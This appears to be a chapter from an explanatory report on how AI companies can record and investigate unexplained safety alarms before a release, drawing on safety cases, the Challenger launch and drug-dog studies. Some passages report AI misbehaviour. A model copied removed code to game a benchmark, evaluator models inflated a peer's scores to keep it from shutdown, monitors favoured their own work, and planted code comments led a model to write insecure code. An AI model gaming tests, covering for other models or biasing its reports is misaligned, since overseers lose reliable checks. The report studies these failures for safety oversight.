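A halt is worthwhile only if investigators use the time to look for the fault. They also need to record the alarm where the person who decides on the release will see it. The record could go in the safety case, a document some AI companies already write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

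### How a safety case records doubts

A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has just installed a light. The main claim is that the light works. The argument is that it works if the bulb, switch and wiring are all sound, and there is evidence for each. The case also needs a side-claim that these three parts are all that matter.

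For an AI release, the main claim might be that the system has no severe fault. The smaller claims would address the kinds of fault the company has tested for, and the side-claim would be that these tests cover every severe fault.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to rubber-stamp a decision. They also argue that safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on failing to find problems in the finished system, whereas aircraft engineers can also point to safe choices throughout the design. A case that rests mainly on tests that found nothing wrong is weak wherever the tests have gaps.

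Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and colleagues use, is meant to counter this bias. Developers must look for doubts about their own case, and outside reviewers can add more. Each doubt goes into the case as a defeater, attached to the part it calls into question. A defeater can start as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates the defeater, that part of the case counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim.

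Investigators may dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or turn it into a specific objection and try to confirm or refute it. If they confirm the objection, the developers must change the system or the safety case, or justify accepting the flaw because the remaining risk is small enough. If they refute it, the objection can stay in the file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

In the example of the light, the defeater challenges the side-claim. The bulb, switch and wiring may all be sound today, but one of them could soon fail, and the case does not account for that. An unexplained alarm usually challenges the side-claim too. A tester who says that something is off about a chatbot is doubting the claim that the tests cover everything important, not disputing any test result. That claim was the weak point in OpenAI's review of GPT-4o in April 2025, since none of the tests used in the launch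 decision measured sycophancy.

### How much one doubt can matter

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of a case. They used a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The fragment depends on seven judgments, three about evidence and four about side-claims, and all seven must be right. If they are independent and the developer has the same confidence p in each, 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment requires

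p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so the seven must share a total of 5 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent each. The answer is almost the same. If confidence in one part falls to 90 per cent and the other six stay at 99.3, confidence in the fragment falls to about 86 per cent.

A single vague alarm can therefore stop a company from being 95 per cent confident that a release has no severe fault, even if the company has no other doubts. In the worked example from the halt rule, an alarm from an overseer with a likelihood ratio of 6 put the chance of a severe fault at 5.7 per cent.

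Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 per cent on claims involving uncertain future events. They also point out that the result depends on the structure of the argument. If two separate arguments support the same claim, a doubt about one of them may reduce confidence in the claim much less than it would with a single argument.

The logical rules of Assurance 2.0 are stricter than the arithmetic. If investigators can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it challenges remains unsupported. Taken literally, this rule would let an alarm that nobody can resolve block a release forever, which is the main weakness of halting by default. A company can avoid this by accepting the doubt as a remaining risk, but it must then show that the likelihood and possible harm are tolerable, which it can do using the halt threshold.

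### Unease as a reason to search

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that unease about a safety case should trigger a search for particular weaknesses, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone has played down. If the unease remains after the investigation, it would become a defeater. Otherwise, it would be recorded as resolved. GPs similarly use gut feelings about cancer as a prompt to gather evidence.

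The rule covers the decision-maker's own unease about the case. Extending it to a tester's unease about the system is reasonable, but it creates a new difficulty. Decision-makers know whether their own unease has gone, but they have to rely on what a tester tells them. A tester may say the unease has gone because the investigation succeeded, or because everyone is waiting to launch.

The rule has also had only a limited trial. A team of four spent 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that was considering an AI coding agent. They devised tests of how well a decision-maker understood the safety case, but did not take them. One participant wrote that the argument's "total completeness here makes me wary in and of itself". Another worried that the AI might deliberately underperform when tested. The participants could explain the unease they recorded, so the trial provides little evidence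 about how the rule would work for unexplained alarms.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also distinguish two ways decision-makers can rely on part of a safety case. With direct grasp, they can reconstruct and defend that part themselves. With warranted deference, they can't do this, but they understand the part's role and have defensible grounds for trusting the people who do grasp it. Decision-makers must state those grounds, so that a reviewer can see which parts they grasp themselves and which they take on trust.

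An unexplained alarm doesn't quite fit this scheme, because the tester's record is the only reason to trust it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave open what would justify deference in a long chain, such as one where a chief executive trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. For alarms, a measured error rate is a good candidate for that justification, since everyone in the chain can check it.

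### Whether a track record counts as a rationale

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) seems to rule out unexplained alarms altogether. It reviews 46 papers and proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. Each card must state a rationale and the assumptions behind it. Gohar and colleagues complain that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work," and argue that nobody can properly evaluate or rebut a challenge without knowing its rationale and assumptions.

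Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, allow a doubt to be vague before anyone has explored it. A company could follow both approaches by accepting the alarm at once and asking for the rationale after the investigation. It would still have to decide what to write if the overseer remained uneasy and nobody had found out why. The card below uses the invented example and gives the overseer's track record as the rationale.

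| Field on the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | The company's tests cover every severe fault |
| Description | The overseer is uneasy about this release and cannot name a fault |
| Source | A hands-on session, before the overseer saw test results or spoke to colleagues |
| Rationale | In a planted-fault test, the overseer flagged 24 of 40 faulty releases and 4 of 40 clean ones |
| Assumptions | Real faults resemble the planted ones, and the overseer is as ready to raise an alarm as in the test |
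| Likelihood and impact | A 5.7 per cent chance of a $300 million loss |
| Component and context | Unknown |
| Response | A three-day halt with a search |

This rationale meets the main objection because colleagues can rebut it. If they discover that the overseer raises alarms about roughly half of all ordinary releases, or has never been tested on this kind of system, the defeater loses most of its force. The overseer's alarm is informative because it raised one about only 4 of the 40 clean releases, whereas anyone could write "unless it doesn't work" about every system.

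The blank entry for component and context is a more serious problem. Gohar and colleagues cite John Rushby's view that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope, and indeed no test of a single component could clear this alarm. A track record is therefore a good enough rationale for opening an investigation and for estimating the risk that remains, but engineers can't use it to work out what to fix.

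The cards are largely untested. Gohar and colleagues present two case studies, one on small drones and one on molecular devices, and leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record doubts selectively to make a case look stronger than it is.

### Steps in an investigation

The overseer should record the alarm before discussing it with anyone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides a model for this. Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted any concerns. The team then analysed the argument together and listed specific defeaters.

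One of these defeaters concerned the premise that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They also cited a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, although that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

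An overseer can keep the first note short. They should state how strong their unease is, what they were doing when it began, what they already knew about the release and whom they had spoken to. They can include a guess at the cause if they clearly mark it as one.

Investigators should then ask the overseer what would make the unease go away. In one of their tests, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ask decision-makers to state what evidence would change their recommendation, and a similar question may help an overseer who cannot say what is wrong. Suppose a tester answers, "I'd feel better if it told me just once that my plan was bad." Investigators can now test the model for flattery, even though the tester didn't accuse it of that. The answer may be no more accurate than other explanations people give for their feelings, so it should guide only part of the search. If the tester can't answer,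 investigators may never be able to resolve the tester's concern, and the time limit on the halt becomes more important.

The third step is to compare the release with the previous version. Investigators can give both versions the same prompts and show the tester ten unlabelled pairs of answers. If the tester picks the new version as the worrying one in at least nine pairs, there is almost certainly a real difference, because a tester who was guessing would do this only about 1 per cent of the time. Investigators can then vary the topic, the length of the conversation or the model's instructions to see when the difference disappears. If the tester does no better than guessing, the tester's unease may depend on something the short samples left out, such as how the model behaves over an hour.

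This comparison can reveal only what has changed. GPT-4o's earlier version, GG, was also too sycophantic, so the comparison would not have revealed a fault that both versions had to the same degree. The difference may also be harmless, since users and testers often dislike a new style at first.

For AI agents, which may take thousands of actions, investigators need help with the comparison. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that finds unusual behaviour without a list of faults to look for. It splits the agents' records into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarises each action, leaving out details of the particular project, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. With two versions of a model, the score at any point x on the map is

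D(x) = f_new(x) − f_old(x)

where f_new(x) and f_old(x) measure how densely each version's actions cluster around that point. A high score marks something the new version does much more often than the old one. The tool does not judge whether the behaviour is bad. A person reads a few examples and decides.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The map showed a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's history. The model was copying the original code, which was still there. After the test's maintainers fixed the problem, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent. An AI judge might have missed the copying, because Claude Opus 4.6 rated a similar action from another test as routine until Zhong and colleagues gave it a report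 of the problem.

The tool also saves time. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour.

| Test | Random order | Order suggested by Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 91 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | 29 | 3 |

These counts cover only the group of records that contained the misbehaviour. That suits an investigation of an alarm, because investigators already know which release to examine. However, the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the tool did about as well without it on the other two tests. All three tests also involved conspicuous actions, such as editing a test file. A chatbot that flatters its users may take no unusual action, so an empty map would be little help in judging whether a tester who had only talked to the chatbot was right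 to be uneasy.

Finally, the company should seek a second opinion from an overseer who doesn't know about the alarm. It can mix the new release with older versions and ask the overseer to judge each one. It should do this on the first day, before word of the alarm spreads, because the second opinion is weaker evidence if the first has influenced it.

### What it means to find nothing

Most investigations will find nothing, because most alarms about rare faults are false. Finding nothing is more reassuring when the search was likely to find a real fault.

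Imagine 1,050 alarms like the one in the example. At a 5.7 per cent chance of danger, 60 of the releases are faulty and 990 are safe. The three-day search would find a real fault 60 per cent of the time, so it finds 36 of the 60 and misses 24. It also finds nothing in the 990 safe releases. Of the 1,014 releases in which the search finds nothing, 24 are faulty, or about 2.4 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of danger before the search and e is the share of real faults it would find, the chance after an empty search is

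p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

The halt lapses in the worked example because the result is below the 3.3 per cent threshold for another three-day halt. A weaker search would leave much more doubt.

| Share of real faults the search would find | Chance of danger after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

A weak search that finds nothing offers little reassurance, because it would probably have found nothing even if the fault were there. The clearest example is rerunning tests that a release has already passed, which reveals almost nothing about faults those tests do not measure. In the worked example, a search must be able to find at least 43 per cent of real faults to bring the chance of danger below 3.3 per cent.

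Investigators tend to judge a search by the effort they put into it, so the company should use planted faults to measure how often searches succeed. Suppose investigators find 12 of 20 planted faults. That is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true success rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If a search then found nothing, the chance of danger would be between 1.1 and 3.7 per cent, so the company could not be sure that the chance was below the threshold. The success rate may also be much lower for faults unlike those the company planted.

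The calculation assumes that investigators never mistake a harmless oddity for a fault. If they made that mistake in 20 per cent of safe releases, they would report 198 false discoveries along with the 36 real ones, and only about 15 per cent of discoveries would be correct. If a search found nothing, there would still be a 2.9 per cent chance that the release was dangerous. Investigators should therefore confirm any discovery before the company withdraws a system because of it.

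A search that finds nothing does not refute the alarm, because the search misses 24 of the 60 real faults. The company should record the alarm as "resolved" only if investigators have explained the tester's unease, for example by finding a harmless change in wording that the tester recognises as the cause. Otherwise it should record a remaining risk of 2.4 per cent, the monitoring it has arranged and the events that would reopen the investigation. If the tester is still uneasy after the search, the company should not multiply the odds by 6 again, because this is the same alarm and the planted-fault test did not measure how strongly unease that persists after a search indicates a fault.

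### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had argued for a delay. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints, because the forecast for launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

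According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told NASA officials in a teleconference that the cold could make the seals slower to close. When they asked him to quantify his concern, he said that he couldn't, because he didn't have the data, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately and reversed their position.

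Boisjoly testified that the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who had presented the original recommendation, described the same reversal: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

The engineers had partly explained their alarm by naming the part, describing how it might fail and presenting some evidence. After the 53°F flight, inspectors had found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had leaked past the first one. NASA officials objected that there had also been a leak on a 75°F flight, and Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight was much worse. Because the engineers had reasons but could not quantify their concern, the case is strong evidence against demanding proof of danger but weaker evidence for trusting a feeling with no reasons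 behind it.

A short investigation might have supplied the number. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The pattern became clear when the Presidential Commission included the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But the records already existed, and the planned launch was far colder than any flight in the table.

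A one-day halt would also have been a modest request. NASA had already postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, was worried instead about a permanent 53°F limit, which might have prevented launches until April. A halt with an expiry date would have let NASA decide whether to wait and check without also deciding whether to adopt a new limit. However, the case is famous because the engineers were right, and it does not show how often similar warnings before other launches were wrong.

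NASA's records had also made the problem easier to overlook. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a team was still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who first requested the closure, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA wanted to clear problems that had been open for a long time. Five days before Challenger's launch, the system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this entry was an error, and that because of it the problem did not come up as an open constraint in the flight readiness review.

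## Guarding against false, suppressed and self-serving alarms

If an overseer can delay a launch without giving reasons, an invented alarm looks the same as an honest one, and colleagues cannot expose it by testing the overseer's reasons.

Staff on a rival team could invent an alarm to hold up a competing model. In the worked example, each invented alarm that led to a three-day halt would cost the company $6 million. An overseer who fears being blamed for missing a fault could raise an alarm about every release. A manager with a launch date to meet has a motive to discourage alarms, and an unexplained alarm is easy to discourage because the tester has no evidence to defend it. Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the Challenger engineers even though the engineers had brought data.

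An outsider can also set off a monitor model's alarms so often that staff stop paying attention. Suppose a monitor raises 20 alarms a day, 10 of them genuine, and staff have time to check 40. If an outsider triggers another 180 with harmless requests, staff who pick 40 of the 200 at random will on average check only 2 of the 10 genuine ones. Triggering that many need not be difficult, since the probe that Google DeepMind chose for Gemini flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions. At that rate, about 2,700 such questions would produce 180 false alarms.

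### How incentives move the threshold

Incentives can distort an overseer's alarms even if the overseer is honest. Suppose that missing a fault costs an overseer 10, in lost pay or reputation, that a false alarm costs 1, and that being right costs nothing. If the overseer thinks a release is dangerous with probability p, silence costs 10p on average and an alarm costs 1 − p. Raising the alarm is the better choice when

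10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

An overseer who faces no penalty for false alarms does best to raise the alarm however unlikely the danger. If a false alarm would end the overseer's career, a penalty of 1,000, raising the alarm is the better choice only when the danger is more than 99 per cent likely, so the overseer will almost always do better to stay silent.

When faults are rare, penalising misses ten times as heavily as false alarms can still discourage alarms. The table applies different penalties to the overseer from the planted-fault test, who flagged 60 per cent of faulty releases and 10 per cent of clean ones. It assumes that 1 per cent of releases have a severe fault, that the overseer takes this into account, and that the strength of the overseer's unease follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and safe releases.

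| Cost of a false alarm, if a miss costs 10 | Overseer speaks up above | Faulty releases flagged | Safe releases flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.22 | 2.2% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 23% | 1.2% | 20 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3% | under 0.01% | about 150 |

When the penalty for a false alarm is 1, the overseer catches 23 per cent of severe faults instead of 60. This is because few releases seem more than 9 per cent likely to be dangerous, not because the overseer has become less skilled. To reproduce the test behaviour, the company would have to penalise a miss about 45 times as heavily as a false alarm. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a likelihood ratio measured under one set of penalties will not hold under another.

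American police departments show what can happen when false alarms carry little penalty. Some use civil forfeiture laws to keep money found in a car after a drug-detection dog alerts. A former handler, Andy Falco, argues in NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) that departments therefore care mainly about how many cars their officers stop and how much money they seize. Falco testifies for defence lawyers, so he is not neutral, but the incentive he describes is real. The young GP who had learned never to write "gut feeling" in a referral letter faced the opposite pressure.

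### Rewarding honest probabilities

A company could ask overseers for a probability of danger instead of a yes-or-no alarm, and reward them according to a scoring rule. A rule is called proper if people get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. One of the best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It gives a penalty of

(q − o)²

where q is the reported probability and o is 1 if the release turns out to be dangerous and 0 if it is safe.

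Suppose an overseer believes that a release has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Reporting 20 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Reporting zero to please a manager raises it to 0.20, and exaggerating to 50 per cent raises it to 0.25. In general, if the overseer believes p and reports q, the misreport adds (q − p)² to the average penalty, so an honest report always has the lowest average penalty, and the overseer never has to explain the number.

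When faults are rare, overseers gain almost nothing by reporting honestly. If an overseer believes that a release has a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, reporting that figure instead of zero lowers the average penalty by only 0.0036. Over ten such releases, there is a 54 per cent chance that none is dangerous, and an overseer who always reports zero would then get the better score. A company with five major releases a year would need two years to collect those ten results.

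A halt can also prevent anyone from learning the outcome. Suppose an overseer reports 60 per cent, and the company halts the release and retrains the model without finding a fault. If the company counts the release as safe, the overseer receives a penalty of 0.36 for what may have been a correct warning. If it leaves halted releases out of the score, overseers can exaggerate without penalty, because any report high enough to cause a halt goes unscored. It would help to test the halted version further and to score overseers mainly on planted faults, where engineers know the answer. But no scoring rule will deter someone who gains more from a delay than they lose from a bad score.

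### What dog handlers expected to find

Overseers can also raise false alarms without any motive, just because they expect to find something. Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested this with 18 teams of handlers and dogs that detected drugs, explosives or both. According to their university, UC Davis (2011), the certified teams searched four rooms of a church that none of them had visited before. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the location of one. But they had hidden no drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. They did hide sausages and tennis balls in two of the rooms, one with red paper and one without, to attract the dogs.

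Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. Handlers reported 225 alerts, with at least one in 85 per cent of the searches. In the rooms with red paper, they reported alerts more often at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausages and balls, which suggests that the handlers' beliefs mattered more than the dogs' own interest.

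The average number of alerts per search did not differ between the four conditions, although searches with no alerts were more common in the rooms without paper. The experiment is therefore good evidence that handlers' expectations affect where alerts occur. It is weaker evidence about how many alerts those expectations cause, because every handler had been told to expect scents in every room, so there was no comparison group that expected none.

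Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, raise further objections. At the start of each testing day, an experimenter had briefly put containers of marijuana and gunpowder in each room to make the story convincing. Some dogs may have smelled the leftover scent, and the researchers ran no searches in rooms that had never held the containers. The scent could plausibly explain some of the 225 alerts, but not why they clustered around the red paper. The researchers also made no video recordings, so nobody can tell whether handlers unconsciously signalled to their dogs or reported alerts that the dogs never gave.

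A later experiment found no significant difference in false alerts between handlers who knew that one search area was empty and those who did not. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) had 20 professional and 39 amateur sport teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. In the empty area, 40 per cent of professional teams and 51 per cent of sport teams gave a false alert. But informed and uninformed handlers later reported similar expectations of finding a target there, so the information may not have changed what they believed, and the experiment is a weak test of whether handlers' beliefs affect false alerts.

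DeChant and colleagues found that sport handlers who had been told about the empty area searched it for 69 seconds less on average. If testers of AI systems behave similarly, they may look less carefully after hearing that a release is safe, or find something wrong with a sound model after hearing that colleagues are worried.

Testers can guard against this by recording their judgment before they see test results or talk to colleagues. The company should also withhold the launch date from them and, where possible, the name of the team that built the model. But a tester who doesn't know what has changed may look in the wrong place, so the company can ask for one judgment without this information and another with it, and keep both.

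Blind testing matters most when an alarm is meant to provide evidence beyond what people already suspect. Ensminger and Papet point out that if a handler passes a hunch to the dog, the dog's alert does not independently support the hunch. One officer told NPR that his dog alerted about 99 per cent of the time because police already knew what was in the car. If police did know, the dog adds very little, and if they didn't, a dog that alerts this often will still lead to searches of most drivers whom they wrongly suspect.

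### Monitor models that judge themselves and their relatives

Companies often use one language model to check another, or even to check its own work. The clearest evidence of bias in self-checking comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested how ten models rated the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. Models rated the same action better when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, comments planted in the code had led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own work.

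The bias was strongest for bad work, which made the ratings less useful for distinguishing good work from bad. When models rated whether their code was correct, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation but 0.89 when they wrote and rated the code in a single response. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem seems to come from the structure of the conversation. Companies can reduce the bias by having the monitor judge each action in a new conversation.

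Ordinary tests can miss this bias. Engineers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker or absent on such examples. A company could therefore measure low error rates in testing and then use the monitor in a setting where those rates do not apply.

Evidence that models favour answers from their own family is more mixed. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers. A family's answers did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from the same family than with the other judges. Answers from Google's Gemma, for example, won about 54 per cent of comparisons with a Gemma judge and 46 per cent with the others, counting ties as half. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, as the judges chose a different winner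 in 55 per cent of cases when the same two answers appeared in reverse order.

All four families date from 2024, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern in rankings of eight medical answers. On average, judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answers, so it does not separate a preference for the family's answers from a preference for the judge's own.

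Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute much of this apparent favouritism to a judge's uncertainty on questions it answers badly. On such questions, the judge often preferred its own poor answer to a better one, but it often did the same when they replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, leaving a smaller bias that was real.

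*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, found no material self-preference in its three judges. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked itself last, though its leniency towards all 25 models made it seem to favour itself. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias.

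Most of these studies measured judgments of quality rather than alarms about danger. They justify testing a monitor for bias, but they don't justify assuming that every monitor will protect related models.

A monitor may also change a rating because of its consequences. Potter and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* evaluator models inflating another model's scores to keep it above a shutdown threshold.

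A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found that models protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected other models from shutdown, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The inflated score is a problem for a company that relies on a monitor, whatever the motive. The evaluators learned about the other model, and what a low score would mean for it, from material they received with the task. A company can withhold such details from its monitors, just as it withholds the launch date from a human tester.

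The monitored model can also change, because training a model against a monitor can silence the alarm without removing the fault.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest protection against invented alarms is to limit how many halts each overseer can trigger. Suppose a company makes five major releases a year and allows each overseer two halts a year. An honest overseer with the error rates from the planted-fault test would need a third halt in only about 1 per cent of years, while a saboteur could stop two releases instead of five. The limit works badly when several releases in a row have faults. For example, if a new training method puts the same fault into every release, the overseer who notices it will soon run out of halts. The company should therefore not count alarms that investigators confirm toward the limit, and should still record and investigate any alarm above it.

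A similar limit on each customer account would help against outsiders who flood a monitor with harmless requests, though a determined attacker can open many accounts.

A second opinion from an overseer who doesn't know about the alarm can also guard against abuse. How much it helps depends on what the company does when the two overseers disagree. The figures in the table hold if both overseers have the error rates from the planted-fault test and make independent errors.

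| Rule for a halt | Faulty releases halted | Safe releases halted | Safe releases halted if one overseer always raises an alarm | Faulty releases halted if one overseer always stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single overseer decides | 60% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 36% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Either alarm is enough | 84% | 19% | 100% | 60% |

Requiring two alarms to halt a release protects best against a saboteur, but it lets a manager get a faulty release through by silencing only one overseer. If either alarm is enough, the manager has to silence both overseers, but a single saboteur can halt a release. A company worried about both kinds of abuse could respond to one alarm with a limited release or closer monitoring, and halt only for two. It would still miss some faults that a halt on a single alarm would have caught.

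An AI model could serve as the second reader for much less money than a person, but its errors may not be independent of the first reader's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Two monitors from different companies may therefore agree more often than assumed in the table.

Planted tests can expose an overseer who always raises an alarm as well as one who never does. They work against deliberate abuse only if overseers can't tell a test from a real release. Otherwise, a saboteur could be honest in the tests and lie about real releases. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designs certification tests for drug dogs in which neither the handler nor the examiner knows where the drugs are. According to NPR, Helfers rolls dice to choose the hiding places, so sometimes there is nothing to find for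 several searches in a row. Some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers could not accept that there was nothing there. An AI company should likewise order its planted tests randomly, so that long runs of clean releases are possible.

Such tests take reviewers' time and can damage trust. Handlers felt that Lit and colleagues had tricked them. Lit could not get their cooperation for further research and called the study "a real career-ender". A company can avoid much of this resentment by telling overseers in advance that some releases will be tests, without saying which.

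A company can protect overseers from pressure before a launch by having them report to someone who decides their pay and promotion but is not responsible for the launch date. Legal protection for people who raise alarms serves a similar purpose. But a separate safety department may get the blame for every fault it misses and face no consequences for delays, which pushes it to raise alarms at the slightest suspicion. Its staff may also lose the daily contact with a model that helps them notice when something has changed.

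Finally, a company can keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If an outside organisation holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, it can detect any later change to the existing entries. The log should cover every review, including those that raised no alarm. The handler of Aldo, the dog in *Florida v. Harris*, recorded alerts in the field only when they led to an arrest, so nobody could count the dog's false alerts.

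A complete log can also reveal pressure on overseers. If they normally raise alarms about 10 per cent of releases, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that 30 independent reviews in a row would produce none. But the log will not include alarms that managers talk testers out of recording. Permanent records may also make testers reluctant to report a weak feeling that could later embarrass them, so the company should make clear that it will not punish honest alarms that prove false.

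## Assigning responsibility for a halt and for an override

A complete log records who raised an alarm and who overrode it, but this doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the result. If a release goes wrong after an override, people tend to blame whoever made the final decision. That may be unfair to a manager who relied on error rates that someone else measured badly.

### The overseer, the decision-maker and the organisation

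The overseer is responsible for reporting honestly, which means recording any unease before seeing test results and telling investigators, as far as possible, what prompted it. The overseer is not responsible for being right every time. In the worked example, the overseer misses 40 per cent of faulty releases and flags 10 per cent of clean ones, and the company knew this when it chose to rely on that person.

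Whoever decides to halt or to override an alarm is responsible for that decision. The decision-maker should be one named person, because each member of a committee can claim to have gone along with the others. A manager who halts on every alarm avoids this responsibility as much as one who ignores them all, since neither weighs the alarms.

The organisation is responsible for having tested the overseer and for knowing how often its searches find real faults. Individuals can't do this themselves, because a tester cannot plant the faults in their own test, and a manager with a launch in two days has no time to arrange 80 trial reviews.

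A monitor model cannot be honest or dishonest, so the engineers who chose its threshold and test data must answer for what its alarms mean.

Suppose a company searches for three days after an alarm, finds nothing, releases the system, and then discovers a severe fault. If the overseer's record and the search were both sound, and the manager weighed them properly, nobody is to blame, because about 2.4 per cent of such releases are faulty even when everyone does their job. If the manager never looked at the record, the manager is at fault. If the search found 60 per cent of planted faults only because they were much easier to find than real ones, the organisation is at fault. If the overseer played down the alarm to please a colleague, the overseer shares the blame with anyone who applied pressure.

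### Whether anyone can answer for a decision based on a feeling

A critic could object that this division leaves a gap in accountability. To hold people to account, others must be able to ask why they acted and judge the answer. If a manager halts a launch because a tester feels uneasy but can't explain why, others seem to have no explanation to judge. The team that built the system cannot contest the decision, and a manager who wanted a delay for other reasons could use the tester's unease as an excuse.

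The manager can give reasons for a halt even when the tester has none to add. In the worked example, the manager could cite the overseer's record in the planted-fault test, the resulting 5.7 per cent chance of a severe fault, and the average loss of about $10.3 million that a $6 million halt would avert. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the test, the base rate, the estimated loss or the strength of the search. A police officer can likewise defend a drug search by producing the dog's training record.

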